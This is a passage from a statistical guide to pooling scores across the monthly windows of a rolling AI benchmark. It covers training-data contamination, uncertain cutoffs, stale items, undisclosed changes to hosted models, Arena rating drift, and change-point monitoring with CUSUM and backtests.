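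The prior on c determines how much the exposed windows contribute to the pooled estimate. The analyst subtracts the prior mean of c from the exposed score and adds the prior variance to that score's sampling variance. The analyst then averages the adjusted score with the clean score, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

| Prior on the exposure effect (points) | Estimated clean score |
|---|---|
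| Exactly 0 (complete pooling) | 57.0% ± 2.9 |
| 5 ± 2.5 | 53.4% ± 3.2 |
| 5 ± 5 | 53.0% ± 3.9 |
| 10 ± 5 | 51.0% ± 3.9 |
| Flat (cutoff mask) | 52.0% ± 5.0 |

Complete pooling and the mask are the two extremes of the same model. Priors in between recover some precision, but most of it comes from the prior itself. With a prior of 5 ± 5 points, the posterior for c is 6.0 ± 3.9, so the data have barely changed the estimate. A benchmark with many models can give a much better estimate of a shared c if exposure helps all the models about equally.

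A constant effect is also unrealistic, since remembering one answer doesn't help with the next item. A mixture with a hidden contaminated class treats each exposed answer as coming from memory with probability π, and otherwise from ability:

$$P(\text{correct})=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\theta_i$$

where θ_i is the model's chance of solving item i without memory, and a remembered answer is always right. With π = 0.2, an item with a 50% chance gains 10 points. An item with a 10% chance gains 18 points, while one with a 90% chance gains only 2. By Bayes' theorem, a right answer came from memory with probability π/(π + (1 − π)θ_i), which is 71% for the hard item and 22% for the easy one.

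One model's right and wrong answers aren't enough to estimate this mixture, because they show only the overall success rate. Estimating it also requires each item's difficulty, measured on models that hadn't seen the item. Even then, a new model that is unusually good at hard items will look as if it had memorised them.

Zhang and Stadie derive a similar pattern for forecasts. In their model, leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, which reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

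They tested this by training two copies of a language model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes removed for one copy. When the documents for a question appeared 64 times, the gain in Brier score rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. Their formula predicted the gain well for most groups but overstated it for the hardest questions. A single exposure effect for a whole window therefore averages over items with very different gains, and it will change if the mix of difficulty changes.

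### Difficulty trends and recency

For one model, the exposed items are always the older ones. If items also get harder over time, exposure and the difficulty trend both lead to higher scores on older items, so their effects are hard to separate. Adding a linear difficulty trend to the constructed example raises the standard error of c from 6.1 to 10.8 points, which is larger than the assumed effect.

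If a second model was clean on all six windows, the analyst can compare the paired difference between the two models before and after the first model's cutoff, a method economists call difference-in-differences. With a paired standard error of 7.1 points per window, the standard error of c falls back to about 6.1 points.

Clean comparison models can be hard to find. In a set of 12 models and 11 established benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found no clean model for nine of the benchmarks. With 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak. The estimated exposure effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was +1.72 on the log-odds scale when they weighted items equally and −0.78 when they weighted them by precision. They found a stable effect, +0.25, only when they chose a benchmark released midway through the models' cutoffs, so that clean and exposed models overlapped in ability. A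 rolling benchmark has an advantage because its windows fall before some cutoffs and after others.

A model's forecasts get worse as its training cutoff recedes, which can also produce a gap between older and newer questions without any leak. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. A standard before-and-after check would have flagged this gap as contamination.

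They prove that scores and dates alone can't separate leakage from such recency effects, however many questions there are. In the constructed data, the 59.5% on exposed windows could in principle be entirely honest or entirely leaked. Telling them apart requires a further assumption, and they propose two options. The first is that honest performance changes smoothly over time, so a sudden jump at the cutoff must be leakage. The second is that a clean comparison model loses accuracy over time at the same rate as the model under test.

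With small windows, the jump is almost impossible to measure. In the constructed data, the score rises from 54% in window 4 to 60% in window 5, whereas leakage would make it fall, and the standard error of the change is 9.9 points. A poorly matched comparison model can also distort the leakage estimate. For one set of forecasts, a well-matched model gave no significant leakage, while the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose accuracy depended less on recent knowledge, raised the estimate to 0.055.

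### Uncertain cutoffs

All these methods need a cutoff date, and the reported one may be wrong. *Dated Data* (2024) traced which versions of documents language models predicted best and found that effective cutoffs often differ from reported ones. Web crawls contain many old copies of the same page, and deduplication filters miss copies that differ slightly. A model can therefore have learned much less about the months before its cutoff than the reported date suggests.

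An error in the other direction harms a mask more. Suppose the real cutoff comes after window 5, but the analyst believes it comes after window 4. One of the two supposedly clean windows is then exposed, and the masked score is 5 points too high. The estimated exposure effect also falls from 10 points to 5, making contamination look less serious. Dropping an extra window as a safety margin would avoid this, but it would leave the constructed model with only 50 items. SWE-rebench builds in this kind of margin by using the release date.

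Comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff may reveal little about contamination. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 points higher on periods before its stated cutoff, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +8.5 points. The periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty. The paper therefore does not claim that the benchmark is free of contamination, and it notes that a stated cutoff doesn't show which documents a model trained on.

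### The evidence on score drops after cutoffs

The most direct evidence for a sizeable effect comes from LiveCodeBench, which dates its problems by contest. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models that had much later cutoffs, using problems dated within 160 days before or after each tested date. Relative to those models, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither showed a significant drop at any other tested date. A general rise in difficulty wouldn't produce drops at different dates for the two models.

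The 10 points assumed in the constructed example are therefore plausible for programming contests, but the jump isn't a direct estimate of c. In the experiment with two trained copies, the jump was 0.052 while the true average gain was 0.024, partly because training on leaked outcomes also made the model worse on later questions. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found a significant jump for GPT-5.5, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions. Five other models had positive before-and-after gaps but no significant leakage after adjustment. Those tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in Brier score, so they could have missed smaller leaks.

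Evidence from mathematical proofs is less certain. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, which has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Experts marked 435 proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7. Mean and median marks fell after the cutoff for all three models. Ma and colleagues suggest that contamination or difficulty generalising to new problems could explain the drop.

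A change in the mix of problems could also have contributed to the decline. The models averaged 3.09 on problems from the Putnam competition and 1.26 on those from the US team selection test, so replacing a tenth of the problems, all from the Putnam, with selection-test ones could lower the average by almost 0.2 marks. All three models declined, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because they attempted the same problems.

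*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for exposure. It tests whether a model can complete rare code from a project, and then whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. On three open models with known training data, it separated exposed from clean tasks with an area under the curve of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. The paper then compared each model's best published result on all tasks with its result on the clean ones.

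| Model (release) | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% of 132 | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% of 129 | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% of 154 | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% of 174 | 6.7 | 8.7% |

Newer models show smaller relative drops in score, down to 5.2% for one 2025 model, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that newer models generalise better. The trend is much weaker in percentage points, the unit that matters for a pooled score. Claude 3.7 lost about as many points as GPT-4, and its relative drop is smaller mainly because it started from a higher score.

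The drop also overstates contamination, because the clean tasks are harder. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but 14% of Claude 4's clean set. Reweighting Claude 4's results to match the clean set's mix of difficulty accounts for 3.4 points of its 6.7-point drop. The same correction accounts for 2.5 points of GPT-4's 9.5-point drop, which leaves 7.0 points unexplained, compared with 3.3 for Claude 4.

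"Clean" also means something different here than on a rolling benchmark. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, before nearly all the cutoffs, so a clean task is usually one whose fix developers had since removed or rewritten. Such a fix could still have reached the model through an older copy of the code. For models without a published cutoff, Wu and colleagues assumed a date three months before release. The results are good evidence that exposed and clean tasks differ, but they aren't a reliable estimate of the exposure effect for new monthly windows.

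Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found no drop in accuracy after the cutoff on one type of question. They used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and tested eight models with different cutoffs. Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). They suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier.

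Questions closer to the original text of the same papers gave a different result. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs, and three models in a related data set scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. Rewriting 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions removed the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On questions about news events, rewriting only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

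These experiments show that the wording of questions strongly affects the drop, but not that rewritten questions are clean, a reading Zhang and colleagues explicitly reject. They also tested 40 papers known to be in a model's training data, tracing which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The model had trained on every paper, but the rewritten questions probably made the text harder to recall. A prior on c should therefore depend on how the benchmark makes its items, and a value estimated from copied contest problems is probably too high for rewritten ones.

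### Inflated scores and changed rankings

If exposure raised every model's score equally, it would inflate the absolute scores but not change the ranking. Xiao and Cheng found roughly this pattern on four established benchmarks. They compared 47 public models on the original items and on paraphrases of them, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed extra contamination on two separate measures. Their method could detect strong contamination. When they added a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items, it fell 17 places on the paraphrased version.

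*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a much larger effect on forecasting questions. The model ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on 94 clean ones, and Claude Opus fell from second to ninth. Some of this reordering must be noise, because 94 questions measure each model imprecisely and the clean set had a different mix of questions. Xiao and Cheng avoided that problem by comparing two versions of each item, though paraphrasing can't show whether a model has memorised the underlying facts.

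The reassuring result applies least well to a rolling benchmark, where exposure differs between models by design because it depends on where each model's cutoff falls among the windows. The four established benchmarks were old enough for most models to have had similar exposure. A 6.7-point advantage could easily change the order of the leaders, even though it would barely change the order of 47 models with widely spread scores.

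### Stale items

Stale items need separate treatment because their faults usually lie in the item rather than in a particular pairing of model and item. Discounting them by age is reasonable because items tend to break or become obsolete over time, regardless of a model's training cutoff. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the fault.

*Broken tests.* A test that rejects correct solutions lowers every model's score. Suppose no model can pass 10% of the items in the first four windows. On those windows, a model that would have scored 60% gets 54%, and an 8-point gap between two models shrinks to 7.2 points. The first model's completely pooled score falls by 4 points. The two-way model counts most of the loss as extra difficulty, so rankings are distorted less than absolute scores. But if a test breaks after the older models have taken it, for instance because a software package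 is no longer available online, only the newer models lose points.

*Outdated answers.* An answer key can be right when the maintainers write it and wrong a year later. A model with recent knowledge then gets no credit for the correct current answer, while an older model matches the old key. If this affects 10% of the items in the first four windows, a newer model that would have scored 60% loses 6 points on those windows and 4 points in the complete pool. This bias favours older models, so it offsets contamination, which favours newer ones. An estimated pre-cutoff effect measures only the net result. If exposure adds 10 points and outdated answers remove 6, the estimate would be about 4 points, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that both problems were small.

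Items that every model solves raise the average without helping to distinguish the models. If they make up 40% of a window, a 10-point gap on the remaining items becomes a 6-point gap on the whole window. The paired standard error shrinks in about the same proportion, so the evidence for a difference hardly changes, even though the scores on the leaderboard are closer together.

Removing solved items only from old windows creates a new bias. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 items correctly in an old window, and the maintainers retire 10 items that every model solved. Its score on that window falls from 60% to 50% (20 of 40), though the model hasn't changed. If the newest window keeps its easy items, the model appears to have improved. Maintainers need to apply the same removal rule to every window, or keep the retired items in any estimate of the absolute score.

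Item statistics help find faults but can't identify them reliably. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, found that contaminated items had lower difficulty and lower discrimination, while items with writing errors had higher values of both. An automatic filter for low discrimination would therefore tend to remove contaminated items and keep badly written ones. Items that every model solves also look easy and fail to discriminate, so the statistics can't show whether the models learned the skill or just learned the answer. Testing an older model whose training cutoff predates the item's publication can help, because prior exposure to the item can't explain a correct answer from that model.

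## When pooling hides a real change

If a developer replaces the model behind an online service just before the newest window, every earlier window measures the old model. Those earlier results can be clean and correctly marked but still useless for measuring the new model. Pooling them with the newest window moves the score only part of the way to the new model's level, while the standard error stays as small as before.

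### How long each estimate lags

Suppose a model's true score is steady for five windows, then falls by 10 points in the newest one and stays at the lower level. On average, an estimate with fixed weights shows a share of the drop equal to its total weight on the windows since the drop. With six windows, the newest has a weight of 1/6 under complete pooling and B + (1 − B)/6, or 31%, under partial pooling with the earlier B of 0.17.

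| Estimate | 1 window after the drop | 2 windows | 3 windows | 6 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest window only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.7 | 34% | 56% | 70% | 90% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 3.1 points | 31% | 40% | 48% | 62% |
| Kalman filter, 2-point drift | 27% | 46% | 59% | 83% |
| Complete pooling | 17% | 29% | 38% | 55% |

In the first month, the pooled estimates fall by only 1.7 to 3.4 points when the actual loss is 10 points. Their standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so a leaderboard reader would have no reason to suspect a real change.

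Partial pooling initially reflects about as much of the drop as exponential weighting does, but it catches up much more slowly because it doesn't discount windows by age. Re-estimating τ six windows after the drop would help, because the drop makes the windows look more variable, but the estimate would still reflect only about 70% of the drop. A robust mixture has no fixed lag, though it usually fails to react to a drop of this size.

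The lag also applies to improvements. A developer who improves a service by 10 points would see about a third of the gain on a leaderboard with λ = 0.7, and would probably do better to release the update under a new name.

### Testing the last window

The usual test of whether windows differ at all adds up their squared deviations from the pooled score, each divided by its sampling variance:

$$Q=\sum_w \frac{(y_w-\bar y)^2}{\bar y(1-\bar y)/n_w}$$

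If all the windows have the same true score, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of windows minus one. For the six constructed windows, Q is 6.0 on 5 degrees of freedom, close to the expected value of 5 (p = 0.31). But the last window differs from the first five by 15.6 points, or 2.03 standard errors (p = 0.04).

Both results come from the same variation among the windows. Q splits exactly into 4.1 for the last window against the rest (the square of 2.03) and 1.9 for the differences among the first five, where chance alone would produce about 4. The first five windows differ less than expected, which offsets the unusual last window and makes the overall test a poor way to find a single recent change.

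The p-value of 0.04 is valid if the analyst had a reason to test that particular date before seeing the scores, such as an update announced by the developer. It is misleading if the analyst noticed the 44% among the six scores and then tested it. A single break could fall in any of five places, with z-values, oldest first, of 0.8, 0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 2.0. If nothing had changed, the largest of the five would still reach 2.03 in about 15% of records. An analyst who would have reacted to any one odd window, high or low, has six chances of a false alarm, which raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 22%.

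Always testing the newest window fixes the date in advance, but the analyst then repeats the test every month. At the 5% level, a year of such tests has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

### The power to detect a drop

A test can also miss a real change. Suppose the true score falls from 60% to 50%, and an analyst who knows when it fell compares all the windows since the drop with the five before it, using a two-sided 5% test. The table gives the test's power, which is the chance of a significant result. The last column shows the power if the old score were known exactly from a very long record.

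| Windows since the drop | Power against five old windows | Power against an exactly known old score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 31% |
| 2 | 40% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | 65% | 94% |
| 12 | 76% | over 99% |

With one new window, the test misses a 10-point drop about three times out of four and a 20-point drop about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence that the model has stayed the same. Adding new windows raises the test's power, but with only 250 old answers it cannot exceed about 89%, because the old score remains uncertain.

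Evaluators can get much more statistical power by rerunning the service on items it has already attempted, because the choice of items then adds no noise to the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's standard error over five runs on SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks was 0.66 points. If the service were unchanged, the difference between two such sets of runs a month apart would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a 3-point drop would stand out. However, the comparison covers only those tasks, and a new version may have trained on them, which could hide a decline.

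### Undisclosed changes to online models

Changes of this kind are common enough to matter for a six-month record. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over adjacent blocks of 24 samples. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

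Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate is constant, about 35% of endpoints would change at least once during six monthly windows. The rate ranged by company from 2.2 a year on Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which shows that published weights don't guarantee a constant service when another company runs the model. An evaluator who downloads the weights and runs them on fixed software avoids this problem. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than others, because most of the monitored endpoints probably served such models.

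Most of these detections have no independent record to confirm them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

A detected change also may not be a change in capability. The method can detect a single step of further training, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. An alarm is therefore a good reason to rerun the benchmark, but not enough reason to discard the old results. The method would also miss a change that only cuts long answers short, because the first token would stay the same.

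A follow-up method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the reply stops alternating between the two. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight persistent changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Eight events are too few for a precise rate, and the study favoured cheap endpoints.

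One of the eight matches a public changelog. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Pooling results recorded under the old name before and after the switch would average the results of two different models.

### Two episodes at Anthropic

Developers can miss a decline in their own models for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that affected Claude in August and September of that year. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users reported, and the company concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

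A rolling benchmark would probably have missed the misrouting too. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered a 60% score by only half a point on items that take one request each. During the worst hour the loss would have been nearly 10 points, but few monthly tests would have fallen in that hour. The actual loss was presumably smaller, since Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

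*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a decline in Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some resumed sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

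The API, which other software uses to call the model directly, was unaffected, so a benchmark that used it would have measured no change in March and April. A benchmark that ran Claude Code with its default settings could have measured a real change. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, a benchmark with a starting score of 60% would need about 2,100 new items, or 42 windows of 50 items, to detect it with 80% power, even if the old score were known exactly.

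### Shifting prompts on Arena

A rating can also go wrong when every model stays the same but the test changes. Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and sets the chance that i beats j to

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The formula gives each model a single strength, so it assumes that a model's chance of beating a given opponent stays the same over time. That assumption fails if users start to ask for different things and the models are good at different tasks.

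Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, simulated the effect of retiring a model while a leaderboard's mix of tasks changes. Four invented models, A to D, competed on two types of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the first type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. In one version all four models competed throughout, and in the other D retired halfway.

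D's retirement changed the order of the remaining models. If D had continued, its later wins over B would have offset its early losses. With an even mix of the two tasks, B would beat D about 55% of the time. Without those later battles, nothing offset B's early wins, and the final ranking placed B and C too high and A and D too low.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking without retirement as the true one. That ranking is the right target for average performance over the whole period, but someone who wants to know which model is best on today's prompts would need to down-weight the first phase even if no model had retired. The simulation can't show how often real rankings change, because its result depends on invented win rates. But the conditions for the problem did exist on Arena, where 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing regularly in battles, while the official list of retired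 models had 47.

The same can happen on a rolling benchmark if a model is no longer tested on new windows while the items shift from, say, short bug fixes to larger features. Its estimated ability still reflects the old mix, and the two-way model can't correct for this.

### Rising standards among Arena voters

Human judges can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing fixed versions of models. Voters see two anonymous answers and can choose one, call a tie or say both are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years.

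Harder prompts don't seem to fully explain the trend, because controlling for language, topic, difficulty and length reduced it only to 1.57 points a month. The trend also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same person (identified by network address) over time. Their data don't include the text of the prompts, so the controls could have missed some change in what people asked. We also can't tell from the votes whether people demanded better answers or just noticed more flaws.

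Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). It had fallen by up to 9 points in the first months of the data, when votes were few, so relative judgements aren't guaranteed to be stable either. The 2024 result still supports pooling differences between models rather than absolute scores.

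Across all of Arena, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period the models improved a great deal, and voters became harder to please by about as much. An analyst with only this series would have concluded that little had changed.

Models with fixed versions made it possible to separate the two. Seventeen of 18 such models appeared to get significantly worse, with "both are bad" votes rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

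The paper also measures how much short-term variation matters, which is rarely done. The standard error of the 1.71-point trend is 0.18 points if the calculation allows for shocks that affect all votes in the same week, but only 0.07 if it does not. Ignoring these shocks would have understated the error by more than half, even with over a million votes.

### A separate record for each version

The most direct protection is to stop pooling when the tested system changes. To make this possible, each record must specify at least the dated version of the model, the company that hosts it, the agent software and settings such as reasoning effort. The changes to Claude Code would have started a new record for anyone testing that product, but not for anyone calling the API.

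Splitting records too readily discards good data, but the loss is moderate at the rates of change that Chauvin and colleagues measured. At 0.86 changes a year, records would last about 14 months on average. At Fireworks' rate of 2.2 a year, they would last between five and six months, about the length of the constructed data. When a change looks minor, the old record can still supply a prior for the new one.

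Version names protect only against changes that someone announces. For the rest, evaluators have to watch the scores.

### Cumulative sums and change-point alarms

Statisticians have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1950s, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for applying it to language models in use. In its general form, the monitor calculates a statistic W from all the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first time T when W exceeds a limit b:

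$$T=\min\{t\ge 1: W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\}$$

Here Z is the monitored score. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the monitor detects a real change.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a classic choice of statistic that dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. To detect drops below a reference score m, start at zero and update after each window:

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+(m-y_t)-k\big)$$

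The allowance k offsets ordinary noise and is usually set to half the drop the analyst wants to detect. Scores more than k below the reference increase the sum and higher scores reduce it, but the sum never falls below zero. A long run of good months therefore can't hide a later decline, as it can in a pooled average.

With a reference of 60%, an allowance of 5 points and an alarm limit of 12, the first three scores in the constructed data leave the sum at zero. The fourth, 54%, is 6 points below the reference and raises the sum to 1. The fifth returns it to zero. The sixth, 44%, is 16 points below the reference, which raises the sum to 11, just under the limit. A seventh score of 52% or less would set off the alarm. The probability of such a score is about 16% if the true score is still 60% and 66% if it has dropped to 50%.

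With these settings and no real change, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every five years. After a 10-point drop, it would take about three months on average to raise an alarm. Testing each window separately, with the limit set for the same false-alarm rate, would take about four months. For a 5-point drop, the CUSUM would take roughly eight months on average and separate tests roughly twelve. The CUSUM is clearly faster, but no statistic can detect a moderate change quickly with 50 items a month.

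A CUSUM of raw scores also reacts when items get harder. Applying it to the gap between the model and one or more fixed reference models, tested on the same items, removes changes that affect all the models. The CUSUM also needs a reliable reference score. The 60% used here comes from five windows and could easily be 3 points off, which would noticeably change both the false-alarm rate and the detection delay.

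Xie notes that after a break, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt. Similarly, a benchmark would stop pooling across the date of the suspected break until someone has checked the service, for instance by rerunning old items. If the alarm was false, the score is less precise for a few weeks.

### Forecasting each new window

Analysts can also use a pooling model to forecast each new window's observed score. A result far outside the forecast range suggests that the old data no longer apply.

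After five constructed windows, the Kalman filter with a 2-point drift predicts an observed score of 59.4% in the sixth, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The actual result of 44% is 1.9 standard deviations lower, which is unusual but just inside a 95% range. The simpler comparison gave 2.03 standard deviations because it assumed a constant true score over the first five windows.

The analyst has to make the forecast before adding the suspicious window to the model. If the two-level hierarchical model is fitted to all six windows, the low score pulls the mean from 59.6% down to 57% and raises the estimate of τ from zero to 3.1 points. The model would then predict 57% for a new window, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The observed 44% is only 1.6 standard deviations below that prediction, so it looks normal partly because it was included in the fit.

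### Printing the latest score

Maintainers can protect readers from most of these problems by printing the latest window's score next to the pooled one. With λ = 0.7, the constructed model's entry would show a pooled score of 54% and a latest score of 44%, with the number of items used for each. A reader who needs the model's current performance could then see that its latest score is 10 percentage points lower than its pooled score.

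A report should always give the latest score with its interval, here 30% to 58%, because readers will otherwise mistake sampling noise for real changes. Even if a model's true score stays at 60%, its scores on two successive windows of 50 items will differ by 10 points or more about 36% of the time.

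## Choosing and testing a pooling rule

Even if we print the latest score beside the pooled one, we still have to decide how the pooled score should use the old windows. The best choice depends mainly on how far the old windows' true scores are from today's, which nobody can observe directly.

### The break-even rule

Take K windows of equal size, each with standard error s. Let b be the average true score of the old windows minus today's true score. The latest window alone has a mean squared error of s². Complete pooling puts (K − 1)/K of the weight on old windows, so its bias is that share of b, and its variance is s²/K. Pooling is more accurate if

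$$\left(\frac{K-1}{K}\right)^2 b^2+\frac{s^2}{K}<s^2$$

Subtracting s²/K from both sides and dividing by the squared fraction gives

$$b^2<\frac{s^2K}{K-1}$$

With six windows and a 7-point standard error, the right-hand side is 49 × 6/5, or 58.8, so pooling is more accurate than using the latest window alone if the old windows are off by less than about 7.7 points. The number of windows has little effect on this limit, which falls only from 9.9 points with two windows towards 7.0 with very many. Window size matters much more, and with 500 items in each of six windows the limit is 2.4 points. In the 7-point case, giving old windows less weight through exponential weights with λ = 0.7 raises the limit from 7.7 to about 9.3 points.

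The break-even limit equals the standard error of the measured gap between the latest window and the older ones, because the variances s² and s²/(K − 1) add up to s²K/(K − 1). Pooling therefore helps when the true gap is smaller than this standard error, and we can rarely tell from the data whether it is.

Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study this problem in general. They note that no way of combining the two estimates can beat the unbiased one at every possible bias. As a reference method, they calculate the weight that would be best if the measured gap were the true one. For independent estimates, the weight on the old data is

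$$\frac{s^2}{(\text{measured gap})^2+s^2+v_{old}}$$

where v_old is the variance of the old average. For the constructed data, with a measured gap of 15.6 points, the weight is 0.16, which gives an estimate of 46.5%.

Under the normal approximation, this estimate has a typical error of 5.2 points when the true gap is zero, compared with 7.0 for the latest window alone. Complete pooling has a smaller error in that case. The estimate's error rises to match the latest window's at a gap of about 11 points and peaks at about 7.7 points, only slightly higher, when the gap is near 20. In the simulations by Oberst and colleagues, it tolerated more bias than any of the four published alternatives they tested.

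### Thresholds and rankings

A rule with a small average error can still be wrong for a particular decision. Suppose a benchmark tests a dangerous skill, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. A model's true score was 45% in five old windows and is 52% in the newest. The 7-point rise is within the break-even limit, and complete pooling has a smaller error than the latest score alone, 6.5 points versus 7.1. But the pooled score reaches 50% only about 10% of the time, compared with about 66% for the latest score.

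Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but a safety rule usually shouldn't. The developer could instead act whenever the upper end of the latest window's 95% interval reaches 50%. That would catch this model about 98% of the time, but it would also trigger the safeguards about two thirds of the time for a model whose true score is 40%. Reducing both errors at once requires more clean items.

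Complete pooling can also get rankings wrong. If model B trailed model A by 5 points for five windows and leads by 2 points after an update, complete pooling still ranks A ahead about nine times out of ten. Pooling again has the smaller squared error, because the update changed the gap by only 7 points.

### Backtesting

A backtest asks how well a pooling rule would have predicted windows that had not yet arrived. The analyst fits the rule to windows 1 to t, forecasts window t + 1, and repeats this for each later t. Statisticians call the procedure leave-future-out cross-validation. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) gives its score, which for forecasts one window ahead is

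$$\sum_{t=T_0}^{T-1}\log p(y_{t+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

Each term is the log of the probability the rule assigned to the actual result, so higher totals are better. The sum starts at T₀ because the rule needs some data before its first forecast.

The more familiar leave-one-out method would predict window 3 from windows 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, explain that this is too optimistic when the task is to predict the future, because later observations influence the predictions of earlier ones. They offer an approximation for models that are slow to refit, but refitting a model to six windows is quick.

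The table shows a backtest of λ on the constructed data, starting after two windows. For each forecast, the discounted counts of earlier right and wrong answers form a Beta prior, which gives a probability for every possible number of right answers in the next window.

| λ | Log score, windows 3 to 5 | Log score, windows 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat prior) | −11.8 | −15.7 |
| 0.5 | −8.3 | −11.9 |
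| 0.7 | −8.0 | −11.9 |
| 0.9 | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| 1 (complete pooling) | −7.7 | −12.0 |

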